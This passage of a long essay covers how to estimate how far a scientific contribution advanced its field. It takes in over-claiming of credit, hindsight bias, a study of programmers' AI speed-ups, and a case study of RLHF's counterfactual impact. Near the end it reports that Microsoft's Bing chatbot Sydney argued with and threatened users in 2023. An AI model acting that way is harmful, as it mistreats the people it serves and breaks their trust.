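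Quantum mechanics comes closest to meeting the challenge. In the standard account, a particle generally has no definite position until someone measures it. In 1927 Louis de Broglie proposed that particles always have definite positions and that a wave guides them, and David Bohm developed the idea in 1952. Its predictions match those of the standard account. The philosopher James Cushing argued in 1994 that physicists could have adopted this version first if a few events in the 1920s had gone differently. An inevitabilist can reply that the two versions also share the same central equation, so they are the same result. That reply is convincing for an engineer building a laser, who could use either version, but not for someone who wants to know what physicists believe about the world.

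The historian Peter Bowler worked out a much more detailed example in *Darwin Deleted* (2013), which imagines that Darwin drowned during the voyage of HMS *Beagle* in the 1830s. Alfred Russel Wallace still reaches the idea of natural selection in 1858, but Bowler doubts that he could have taken Darwin's place. Wallace was a little-known collector who had written a short essay, while Darwin had a scientific reputation and 20 years of evidence. Wallace also did not use the comparison with selective breeding, and Bowler thinks he was more concerned with competition between varieties than between individuals.

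In Bowler's alternative history, biologists still accept evolution in the later nineteenth century. They explain it by means other than natural selection, such as the inheritance of characteristics that animals acquire during their lives, or built-in trends in how embryos develop. Natural selection becomes important only in the early twentieth century, when biologists understand heredity better. Modern biology ends up with much the same theories, but embryonic development is more central and genes are less dominant.

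An inevitabilist can accept nearly all of this. Species do evolve by natural selection, and biologists who went on studying fossils, islands and farm animals would have kept running into the evidence. In Bowler's own story, they eventually discover natural selection. Even the difference in emphasis may be temporary, because biologists in our world have brought the study of embryos and evolution back together since the 1980s. On this view, Darwin changed when the theory was discovered. A contingentist would reply that a century of different emphasis is a real difference, because it affected which experiments people did and which questions they thought worth asking.

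Part of the disagreement disappears if one separates these claims.

| What Darwin might have changed | Bowler's alternative | Type of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of evolution | Still in the later nineteenth century | Small speed-up |
| Natural selection as an important theory | Early twentieth century | Speed-up of about half a century |
| General acceptance of natural selection | Perhaps little later than in reality | Little or none |
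| Relative importance of genes and embryos | Embryos more central | Redirection, perhaps fading |

The third row follows from the actual history. Many biologists doubted natural selection for decades after Darwin published, and most accepted it only in the 1930s and 1940s, once they had combined it with genetics. If that would have happened at about the same time without Darwin, a long delay in the theory would have had little effect on when biologists generally accepted it. These are one historian's judgements about events that never happened, and someone who thinks Wallace would have won over his colleagues could put the delay in the second row at a few years.

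Hacking noted that someone can think a scientific answer was inevitable without thinking the question was. Once scientists ask how fast light travels, the world largely determines the answer, but their decision to ask may depend on their instruments, their rivals and what came before. So a contribution is more likely to be a speed-up if it answered a question many people were asking, and more likely to be a redirection if it persuaded people to ask a new one.

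Inevitabilism also implies little about when results will arrive. Equivalent results might be certain to arrive within 500 years and still be unlikely within 20. For a funder who counts benefits over 20 years, a path that converges only in the twenty-second century is equivalent to one that never converges.

### When a contribution does both

A short speed-up can redirect a field if it comes before a standard is fixed. In the laboratory example, suppose one laboratory chooses a method each month, and someone finishes method A early. Any laboratory that chooses before method B is ready has to use A.

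| A's head start over B | Chance that A becomes the standard |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 month | 67% |
| 2 months | 83% |
| 3 months or more | 100% |

Whoever brought method A forward by three months decided which method the field will use while the lock-in lasts. If method B becomes available in the fourth month, the people who sped it up won't benefit, even if they sped it up by much more than three months. The estimator needs to know when the field settled on a standard as well as when each method became available. For typewriters, the important period was between the arrival of touch typing in the late 1880s and the move to QWERTY in the mid-1890s. If teachers had first taught touch typing on the Ideal keyboard, a lead of a few years might have been enough to change the standard.

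In *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord draws a curve of how well humanity is doing over time and treats the area under it as the total value. One can draw the same kind of curve for the yearly benefit of a research field. An advancement, in Ord's terms, moves the curve earlier by a fixed number of years, which is the effect that D measures. He reserves "speed-up" for a change that makes the curve run faster from then on, so the lead keeps growing. A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount, and an enhancement multiplies its height by a constant factor.

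These categories show what kind of claim a contributor is making. O'Connor and colleagues' estimates imply that the solar project they evaluated was a speed-up in Ord's sense while it lasted and an advancement of 12 years once it ended. Redirecting a field to a method that is always 10 per cent more useful is an enhancement, which can't be described as a shift in dates because the field would never catch up without the contribution.

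The area under the curve makes it possible to compare a redirection with a delay. If a field's yearly benefit is steady, a redirection is worth

share of the yearly benefit gained × years it lasts

If a method is 10 per cent better and the field would have reached it by another route after 20 years, it is worth 0.10 × 20, or two years of the field's benefit. If the advantage starts at 10 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth of its current size each year, the sum is 0.10 / 0.05, which is again two years. A keyboard that made everyone 5 per cent faster for a century would have been worth five years of typing, even though the gain would never have justified retraining a typist. If the advantage never fades, the total has no limit, and the estimator has to choose a horizon or discount later benefits.

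For the kidney test, suppose experts see a 70 per cent chance that the group abroad would have produced a blood test in 2017, and a 30 per cent chance that it would have produced an ultrasound scan in 2015. The scan would have found 80 per cent as many early cases as the blood test until 2030, when a better test would have replaced both. With the blood test, patients lose four years of benefit. With the scan, they lose two full years and then a fifth of the benefit for 15 years, which is equivalent to another three years and makes five in total. The expected loss is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3 years.

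If the experts raised the chance of a scan to 60 per cent, the loss would rise only to 4.6 years, so the estimator would not need to settle whether Hale's team caused a speed-up or a redirection. If the scan found only half as many cases, the same change would raise the loss from 5.7 years to 7.3, and it would be worth looking for a trial that compared the two methods.

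## Why do contributors overstate their effect?

The people who know most about a contribution are usually those who made it, so an estimator has to rely on them. If she asked Hale how many years the kidney test had advanced the field, the answer would probably be too high, even if Hale was trying to be accurate. Part of the error comes from memory, and the rest comes from what contributors can't see and from how funders choose and reward claims.

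### Shares that add up to more than 100 per cent

John Lennon said he had written about 70 per cent of the lyrics of "Eleanor Rigby", and Paul McCartney put his own share of the song at 80 per cent. Schroeder (2017), in *Who's Really Doing the Work?*, uses this dispute to introduce over-claiming, in which the members of a group claim shares of the work that total more than 100 per cent. In a classic 1979 study, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked husbands and wives how much of the housework and other joint activities they each did themselves, and a couple's two answers added up to 103 per cent on average. The couples also claimed too much of the blame for starting arguments, so vanity can't be the whole explanation. People are present for all of their own work but only some of their partner's, and they remember more of their own. Psychologists call this egocentric bias.

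Academic papers are a closer parallel to claims about advancing a field. For *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups* (2006), Caruso, Epley and Bazerman wrote to 484 people who had published papers with at least three authors in five management and psychology journals. One group stated what percentage of the work they had done. The other first wrote down their co-authors' initials and thought about what each person had contributed, then gave a percentage for everyone. Caruso and colleagues multiplied the share each person claimed for themselves by the number of authors on the paper. The result averaged 140 per cent in the first group and 123 per cent in the second.

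Later articles, including Schroeder's, present the 140 per cent as the total that co-authors claimed. Caruso and colleagues warn against comparing that total with 100 per cent, because nearly half of the first authors replied but only 10 per cent of the fourth authors did, and first authors had probably done more of the work. Averaging the claims separately for each author position avoids most of this problem. First authors who considered only themselves claimed 60 per cent on average, second authors 38 per cent and third authors 30 per cent, which adds up to 128 per cent before counting any fourth author. Among those who had thought about their co-authors, the averages for the same three positions add up to 114 per cent.

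Larger groups over-claim more, apparently because there is more of other people's work to overlook. Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, in *Many hands make overlooked work*, found this among co-authors and business students, then confirmed it in experiments that varied group size. In one, 339 visitors to a Chicago museum joined teams of three or six and squeezed a handgrip as often as they could in a minute. Few people care how good they are at this, yet in teams of six whose members rated only themselves, the members' claims added up to 123 per cent of the squeezes. The average across all teams of six was 114 per cent, which implies about 105 per cent for those whose members rated their teammates first. In an earlier study by Kenneth Savitsky and co-authors, some students drew pictures of people they had worked with, then estimated their own share of the work.

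| Group | Total claimed, thinking only of oneself | Total claimed, after thinking of the others |
|---|---|---|
| First three authors of a paper | 128% | 114% |
| Handgrip teams of six | 123% | About 105% |
| Students recalling a group of three to six | 143% | 107% |

Considering the other contributors first is therefore a tested correction, and it takes little effort. Business students claimed less even when they only listed their teammates' names and gave no figures for them, so the effect doesn't come only from a reminder that shares can't exceed 100 per cent. *I Didn't Do It*, by Burnette and Forsyth, who belong to a different research group, reports that students claimed more responsibility in groups with a fixed membership than in groups whose members could change. They suggest that a changing membership makes people think of the others as individuals.

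But the correction can leave a large error. In *(Over)claiming Credit in Collaborations*, Lepper, Mueller-Gastell and Wang (2023) had 291 people solve riddles in groups of three by exchanging written messages. Each person then divided the credit among the three members, with the messages on screen, and earned more if the division matched the judgement of outsiders who had read the same messages. On average, people still claimed 51 per cent for themselves. The outsiders may have missed some thinking that wasn't written down, but the true shares in a group of three must average a third. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because people could see the messages, and those who answered three days later over-claimed by about as much.

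Lepper and colleagues' preliminary results suggest two more ways to reduce overstatement. When group members knew that the others would see their claims, and in most sessions could discuss them first, their claims exceeded the outsiders' ratings by 12.5 percentage points instead of 18. Asking who contributed most also produced fewer errors than asking for percentages. In the original experiment, 70 per cent of participants claimed a larger share than the outsiders gave them, but only 36 per cent claimed a higher rank.

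These corrections can cause trouble in the group. In Caruso and colleagues' study, the authors who claimed the most credit were less interested in working with the same people again after thinking about their co-authors. *When perspective taking increases taking* (Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, 2006) reports related experiments in which considering other members' views made people say it was fair to take less of a shared resource, but led them to take more. An estimator who wants a more accurate number may accept these problems, but a laboratory head trying to settle a quarrel should be more careful.

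A contributor's share of the work is also different from their counterfactual effect. Suppose Hale's team had a chemist, a statistician and a kidney specialist, and no one could have replaced any of them before 2017. Each could truthfully say that the test would have come four years later without them. Their counterfactual effects add up to 12 years, although the team advanced the test by only four. People can also confuse share with effect when they argue over how much of AI investment a technique was responsible for. The experiments show that people misjudge how much of the work they did, which is a share, so we can't use the results as a percentage to subtract from a claim in years.

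### What contributors cannot see

Schroeder describes word-search experiments that come closer to the counterfactual question. Teams circled as many words as they could in a set time. Some had a manager, who organised and encouraged the workers, and others had an observer, who only watched. Afterwards, participants estimated how many words their team would have found without them. Managers thought their teams would have done significantly worse, but teams with observers found roughly as many words as teams with managers.

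In one version, the managers had secret instructions to hinder the team, for example by calling out words that weren't in the puzzle. They overstated their harm as much as other managers overstated their help. Managers who could search for words themselves made more realistic claims. Someone who contributes direction, advice or money may therefore find the effect especially hard to judge. Hale, for example, never saw how her colleagues would have organised themselves if she had left in 2010.

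She also doesn't know about most of her rivals. T₀ is the date when the earliest of them would have finished, so overlooking one can make her estimate of T₀ too late but never too early. Suppose three groups could each have produced the test independently, each with a 10 per cent chance per year. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given year is 27 per cent, so the mean delay without Hale is 3.7 years. If she knows of only one group, she will estimate 10 years.

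A contributor's success makes this worse, because she may never hear of rivals who stopped when she published. Even if she has an excellent memory and no wish to exaggerate, she may not know that her discovery was a forestalled multiple.

A funder can correct the estimate by using interviews and dated records to find the missing rivals, then asking the contributor again. Nobody seems to have tested how much contributors change their estimates after seeing a rival's notebook. Some may instead overestimate the competition, like the structural biologists who overestimated their risk of being scooped. A scientist could sincerely fear several competitors during a project and later tell a funder, just as sincerely, that no one else was close. The funder could check for this by asking her, before she publishes, when a rival would probably succeed, and comparing her answer with what she says later.

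### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can misjudge how much time something saved them even when no rivals are involved. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with 16 experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software they already knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task, and the programmers recorded how long it took. According to Platformer, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running a version of Anthropic's Claude.

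Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by about 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

Egocentric bias doesn't explain this mistake, because the programmers gave too much credit to a tool and too little to themselves. They also didn't have to imagine what another laboratory would have done. But they each did a given task only once, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. If people can get even the sign of this effect wrong for work they have just finished, an unaided impression of a ten-year project's effect deserves little weight.

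METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI now seemed to shorten tasks by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and 4 per cent for the new ones, although both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9 per cent. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

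The slowdown result therefore applies to a small group of programmers using the tools of early 2025. METR thinks programmers probably worked faster with AI by early 2026. It is harder to update the estimate of the gap between belief and measurement, because the later experiment gave no reliable measurement. O'Reilly reports that in METR's May 2026 survey, 349 technical workers said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) warns that surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments, but that it is hard to tell how much of the difference is exaggeration.

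A randomised comparison is the best correction for this kind of error, though the second experiment shows that it can easily fail when people choose which work to submit. The result applies to individual tasks, not whole fields. A programmer who finishes a task in half the time does not advance the field if a rival has already solved the same problem, and nobody can randomly withhold a discovery from a field.

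### Choosing the winners

Even if contributors are accurate, selecting their most impressive claims exaggerates their effect. In fiscal year 1995, the US Department of Energy received about $1.65 billion for applied research and development. When members of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office questioned whether such spending was worthwhile, the department responded with *Success Stories*, a report on 61 technologies and their benefits. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, then checked 15 of the 61.

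GAO's *Energy R&D* (1996) reports problems with the analysis in 11 of the 15 cases. Some were basic math errors, and in others nothing supported the link between the benefit and the department's role. The unsupported links matter most here, because somebody else might have produced the benefit just as soon. GAO accepted that some of the claims were valid. Math errors can also understate a benefit, so the 11 out of 15 figure doesn't measure how much the department exaggerated.

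The choice of cases was a separate problem. GAO noted that the 61 technologies came from a very small percentage of the programmes the department had funded. Even perfect analyses of all 61 would not have shown whether the average programme had advanced anything. GAO also noted that the report did not give the cost of any technology GAO examined.

Selecting the cases with the highest estimates also leads to overstatement, even if no evaluator exaggerates. Suppose a foundation evaluates 20 grants, each of which really advanced its field by one year. If the evaluators' errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of two years, the highest of the 20 estimates will be 4.7 years on average. The foundation will probably put that grant in its annual report, with a figure nearly five times the true one.

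The usual correction is to move each estimate towards the average for comparable contributions:

adjusted estimate = average + [a² / (a² + e²)] × (estimate − average)

where a is how much the true delays typically vary and e is the typical error. If the average delay is one year, the true delays vary by one year and the errors are two years, an estimate of six years becomes 1 + 0.2 × 5, or two years. Statisticians have tested this method thoroughly on other problems. In 1975, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used a form of it to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of a season from their first 45 attempts, and cut the total squared error to less than a third. It is untested for counterfactual delays, where nobody has the true answers. It could also hide a real outlier, since delays are often very uneven and a few may last for decades. An estimator should therefore make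 a smaller adjustment when she has direct evidence, such as a well-dated rival.

### Who benefits from a large number

A scientist who seems to have been the only person near a discovery has a better chance of a prize than one who beat a rival by a week. A funder that saved a field five years will find it easier to raise money than one that saved it five months. These incentives can affect the estimate without anyone lying, because the claimant decides which milestone to use, which rivals to count and when to stop looking for more rivals.

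Within a team, over-claiming may not help the person who does it. In a 2020 study by Stein and co-authors, described in UCLA Anderson Review, only the person who claimed credit accurately scored above 5 on all three measures. But a grant panel or a newspaper is less likely than teammates to notice a false claim because, unlike them, it usually doesn't know who did what.

Paying the riddle solvers for accuracy did not stop them from taking too much credit. Asking contributors to watch for their own bias is also unlikely to be enough. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people rated themselves less prone to various biases than classmates, fellow airport travellers or the average American. Many who had just rated themselves better than average insisted the rating was accurate, even after reading how the bias could have affected them.

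An outside audit is more promising. GAO's check shows that an audit can find unsupported claims, but not whether expecting one makes people more careful. Contributors could also send a claim to their closest competitors before publishing it. This would extend Lepper and colleagues' result from teammates to competitors, but competitors have their own incentives, so the estimator still needs their dated records.

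### Why people claim to have changed the direction

A rival can challenge a contributor who says she saved a field five years. When Anthropic announced its enzyme system, Mestre came forward within days with four years of drafts and messages. If the company had said only that it had sent biology in a new direction, anyone would have found it much harder to produce a document that contradicted the claim.

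People know more about the path a field took than about the paths it could have taken. Hale can point to the hospitals that use her blood test, the companies that sell it and the students who learned to run it. The ultrasound scan that hospitals might have used instead was never developed, so it has no patients or sales. Nobody argues for it, because the engineer who would have invented it went to work on something else and doesn't know what she would have built. People can easily mistake this lack of detail for evidence that no good alternative existed.

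Redirection therefore seems easier to claim than a speed-up, although nobody appears to have counted how often contributors claim each. The obvious correction is to have somebody argue for the alternative, ideally somebody who believes in it. That person would write down who would have developed it, what it would have cost and how good it could have become by now. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and co-authors compared groups in which a member really disagreed with groups in which someone played devil's advocate, and the real disagreement led to better thinking. An engineer who worked on ultrasound and still regrets that it wasn't chosen would be more useful than a colleague of Hale's who has agreed to raise objections. No one seems to have tried this on a claim of redirection.

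### Errors that make an effect look too small

Some biases lead people to understate what a contribution did. The best known is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those who had read that the British won put it at about 57 per cent. In a further experiment, the bias persisted even when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

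A discovery can look inevitable for the same reason. An expert who knows that a blood test for kidney disease works will see why its protein was the right one to measure, and may forget how many others looked just as promising in 2010. He will then overestimate the rediscovery rate and underestimate the delay. Ogburn and Thomas already knew the electric railway had worked when they suggested it was inevitable.

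Researchers have tested one correction on scientific results, which is to ask people how the opposite result could have come about. In 1977, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff described several studies to people and told some of them what the first trial had found. Those people were more confident that later trials would find the same thing than people who had only imagined that result. The difference shrank when they also explained how the opposite could have happened. But the correction can backfire if the task is too hard. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna and co-authors asked people to list ten ways the war with the Gurkhas could have ended differently. People struggled to think of ten, and trying made them think the real outcome had been more likely. An estimator might therefore ask each expert for only one or two specific ways the field could have missed the discovery for another decade.

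Records from before the discovery provide a further check, because they were written without hindsight. If a 2009 review of the subject listed 12 candidate proteins and put Hale's ninth, the right choice was not obvious. Hindsight can still affect which records are chosen, since an estimator who knows the answer may notice the one review that predicted it. Someone who doesn't know the answer could do the search instead.

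People can also stop citing the source of a successful idea. Biologists who mention the double helix seldom cite James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper, because everyone knows what the phrase means. Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. Citation counts then understate how much people use the idea, and experts may have trouble imagining the past without it. Suppose the group abroad learned which protein to measure from a talk that Hale gave in 2010. An expert who thinks of the choice of protein as common knowledge will assume the group would have known it without Hale, and will estimate too short a delay.

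The knowledge that something is possible, which helped Ellis and Merkle so much, may be especially easy to absorb in this way. After 1976 every cryptographer knew that public-key cryptography was possible, and that knowledge no longer seemed like anyone's contribution.

Searching the full text of papers for an idea's name or equations can find uses that citations miss. The estimator can then list what the field learned from the contributor, with dates, and remove those items from the file she gives to the experts. The search works for ideas with distinctive names, but nobody seems to have tested whether removing the items improves the experts' estimates of the delay.

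Contributors may even understate their effect. *On the Genesis of Inflated (and Deflated) Judgments of Responsibility* (2006) traces over-claiming to people's focus on their own contributions. The same focus can lead someone who did little to claim too small a share, even when everyone else did just as little. A chemist who suggested the right protein over lunch may barely remember the suggestion, though Hale spent the next three years following it up. Asking only those who claim credit would probably miss the chemist's suggestion, but asking Hale's whole team where each important idea came from could reveal it.

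## What do the methods give for reinforcement learning from human feedback?

RLHF trains an AI system towards outputs that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the language model that came before ChatGPT. Engineers first trained a language model to imitate roughly 10,000 good answers. People then compared alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the engineers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the language model from changing too much during this last step.

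If two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two options with equal scores each have a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

OpenAI's early work on RLHF, from 2017 to 2020, could have advanced training from human preferences by years but AI as a whole by only days, because larger models, more data and better hardware would have kept coming without it. The two effects therefore need separate estimates. The effect on AI as a whole matters a great deal to the researchers, who did the work to make AI safer and have since faced the criticism that it hastened dangerous systems.

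### Earlier and concurrent work

The idea of reinforcement learning from human feedback is much older than the name. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Cobot, a software agent in a text-based virtual world that learned from people's rewards and punishments in the early 2000s. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a system that learned to predict the scores people gave an agent's actions. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) traces the idea from this work through a decade of research on learning from comparisons, which are easier for people to give than scores. By 2017 there was enough research on the subject to fill a 46-page review in a leading journal, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites.

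*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) usually gets the credit for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it says that its basic approach "has been considered previously". Riad Akrour and co-authors had used the same approach in papers from 2012 and 2014, on small problems and with hand-designed features. Aaron Wilson and co-authors had collected comparisons in much the same way in 2012, but they tested their method on simulated answers, not real people.

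Christiano and colleagues claimed that the scale of their work was new. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. Deep neural networks learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots from between 30 minutes and five hours of these comparisons, without seeing the official score. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of comparisons. The contractors judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did, so the method needed little enough human time to be practical.

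Other groups were close to this step. Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER with deep neural networks that Stone co-wrote, appeared within months of the 2017 paper. Its method was different, since people trained it by giving approval or disapproval as they watched, but someone who wanted to teach a deep network from human judgement could have built on either. If the core result is that deep reinforcement learning can learn from a few hours of human feedback, that result might have come less than a year later without the 2017 paper.

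The same was true for text. At Heidelberg University, Artem Sokolov and co-authors were training translation systems on simulated feedback by 2016. In 2018, researchers in Darmstadt published a system that learned from pairwise preferences between summaries and then used reinforcement learning to write better ones. In September 2019, the same month OpenAI published its first RLHF results on a language model, a team that included some of the Darmstadt researchers reported training a summariser with a reward model fitted to 2,500 human ratings. These systems were small and did one job each. The 2018 and 2019 teams could have read the 2017 paper, so an estimator would need to check how much they took from it before using their dates as T₀.

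*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits the 2017 paper with a key role in drawing deep reinforcement learning researchers' attention to human feedback. That may well be right, but it describes the paper's impact rather than how many years it advanced the field, because Deep TAMER might have drawn the same attention a little later.

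### From Atari to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018. In mid-2017 his colleague Alec Radford helped him try the method on LSTMs, but the results weren't promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, then built a larger team to work on language models. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), written mainly at DeepMind, proposed learned reward models as a general research programme for AI safety.

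| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind publish the Atari and robot experiments |
| September 2019 | OpenAI applies RLHF to GPT-2, a language model |
| September 2020 | OpenAI uses RLHF to train models that summarise text |
| January 2022 | OpenAI releases InstructGPT |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and other people turned the research into products. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in January 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). That was more than five years after the Atari paper, mostly because language models first had to become good enough to be worth steering with human feedback. Christiano says his timetable was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

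Developers no longer use the recipe that made ChatGPT. In May 2023 researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. AI systems now supply many of the judgements that people used to make. Since late 2024 the fastest-growing method has been reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer to a maths or coding problem is correct. Some developers now train separate specialist models and then teach a single model from all of them, as Moonshot did with nine specialists for Kimi K3. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of this larger process, mostly responsible for style and for qualities that a program can't check.

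### Which other laboratories built it?

Casper and colleagues report that by 2023 RLHF was a key part of training Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Hardly any of these cases is independent, so together they are weak evidence that any given laboratory would have arrived at the method on its own.

Anthropic published extensively on RLHF from 2022, but its work has to be left out because two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, were among the six authors of the 2017 paper. DeepMind's work is little better as evidence. It used RLHF in two research systems in 2022, GopherCite and Sparrow, but three authors of the 2017 paper were working there when they wrote it, and Irving later moved there from OpenAI. Google's and Meta's chatbots came after ChatGPT had shown that the method could help make a hugely popular product.

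The absence of an unconnected rival is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had published everything up to 2020 and others had little to gain from rediscovering a published method. Laboratories' behavior after ChatGPT is more informative. Lambert recalls that many companies doubted they needed RLHF at all in 2023, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common saying. Instruction tuning is the first step of RLHF, in which the model only imitates good answers. Companies that hesitated even after seeing ChatGPT might have taken much longer to adopt the full method without it.

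### Would good dialogues have been enough?

Those doubts raise the substitution question for RLHF, which is whether a company could have made much the same product by imitation alone. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT first learned to imitate conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant, and reinforcement learning came afterward. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Liam Fedus of OpenAI says that ChatGPT started from the same language model as InstructGPT and used a similar method, and that the added conversational data made a big difference.

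Christiano argued in early 2023 that supervised training on good dialogues would have had very similar results to RLHF. He compared text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate highly rated answers, with text-davinci-003, which it had trained with full RLHF. Side-by-side tests suggested to him that text-davinci-003 was modestly better. He thought ChatGPT took off because anyone could talk to it for free, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become.

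John Schulman, who according to Manke led the team that developed ChatGPT, seems to hold a view in between. Patel interviewed him in *John Schulman* (2024). According to TwinMind's machine-written summary of the interview, which may have lost some of his qualifications, Schulman says that outsiders could have come close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning, but not with only one round of training on human-written answers. He says people would have had to edit the model's own answers and retrain it on them several times.

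Lambert is more sceptical of imitation. He accepts that a few thousand good examples can transform how a model chats, but says later research has repeatedly shown that preference training adds something developers can't easily do without. Imitation teaches the model to predict the next word of a good answer, while preference training uses judgements of the whole answer and also shows the model what to avoid. Lambert isn't neutral, since he has spent much of his career on RLHF, but companies without that attachment also kept paying for it after 2023.

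Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's argument suggested that the two methods differ little in the quality of their typical answers and more in how often they produce terrible ones. Rare terrible answers barely change an average rating, but a company deciding whether to put its name on a chatbot cares mainly about them.

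### Bing as a test

Microsoft seemed to run the missing experiment in February 2023, when it launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, code-named Sydney, argued with users and threatened some of them. In a comment on the post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the writer Gwern Branwen proposed that Microsoft had trained an early version of GPT-4 on sample dialogues without RLHF. If he was right, Microsoft had tried the next best alternative to RLHF on a stronger model than ChatGPT's.

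Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, called Sydney economically unviable and saw it as evidence that the development of RLHF had mattered a lot. He was willing to bet that Sydney would still fail much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to repair it with more supervised training and no RLHF.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Branwen later described his theory as confirmed, but Microsoft confirmed only that the model was a version of GPT-4. The case that it had no RLHF rests on what Microsoft left out of its account of the training, the short time available and the model's behaviour. Microsoft launched Sydney about ten weeks after ChatGPT, and *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* includes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft the model needed more training. Sydney could also search the web, so reports of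 its strange behaviour could affect its later conversations. Another participant pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, whereas text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which were trained without RLHF, did not.

Sydney is therefore decent evidence that hurried imitation can produce an embarrassing product, but poor evidence about what careful imitation would have achieved. "Unviable" is also too strong, because Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the service running, although outsiders don't know how it retrained the model. Supervised training would probably have produced a popular chatbot, but with more embarrassing failures and perhaps a later launch at cautious companies.

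### Days, weeks or months

The Bing argument was part of a longer exchange between Christiano and Habryka in early 2023 about how much RLHF and ChatGPT had sped up AI as a whole. They gave numbers for different things.

| What to remove | Who is estimating | How much later powerful AI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
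| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano said he would "wildly guess" the first figure. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years, but not in the top ten, and guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days, but both come from the same impression.

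Both men estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release from how much it increased investment in AI. Habryka thought it had added about $10 billion, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano at first found this wildly implausible because he thought Habryka was referring to a much smaller total. Habryka was counting all AI spending by large technology companies, which he guessed at $200–500 billion for 2023. Christiano readily accepted an increase of $10 billion on that total, which is 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one week if it lasted only a year.

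Habryka thought this new money would count for three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards building very capable systems. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks comes from a small chance that the race would make a very large difference. He also worried that more competitors would make AI harder to regulate, which an estimate in weeks doesn't cover.

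Both figures are for ChatGPT's release, not for RLHF itself. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so on his numbers RLHF's share would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot trained by imitation would have had nearly the same effect, so RLHF's share would be close to zero. Most of their disagreement about RLHF is therefore about how well a substitute would have worked.

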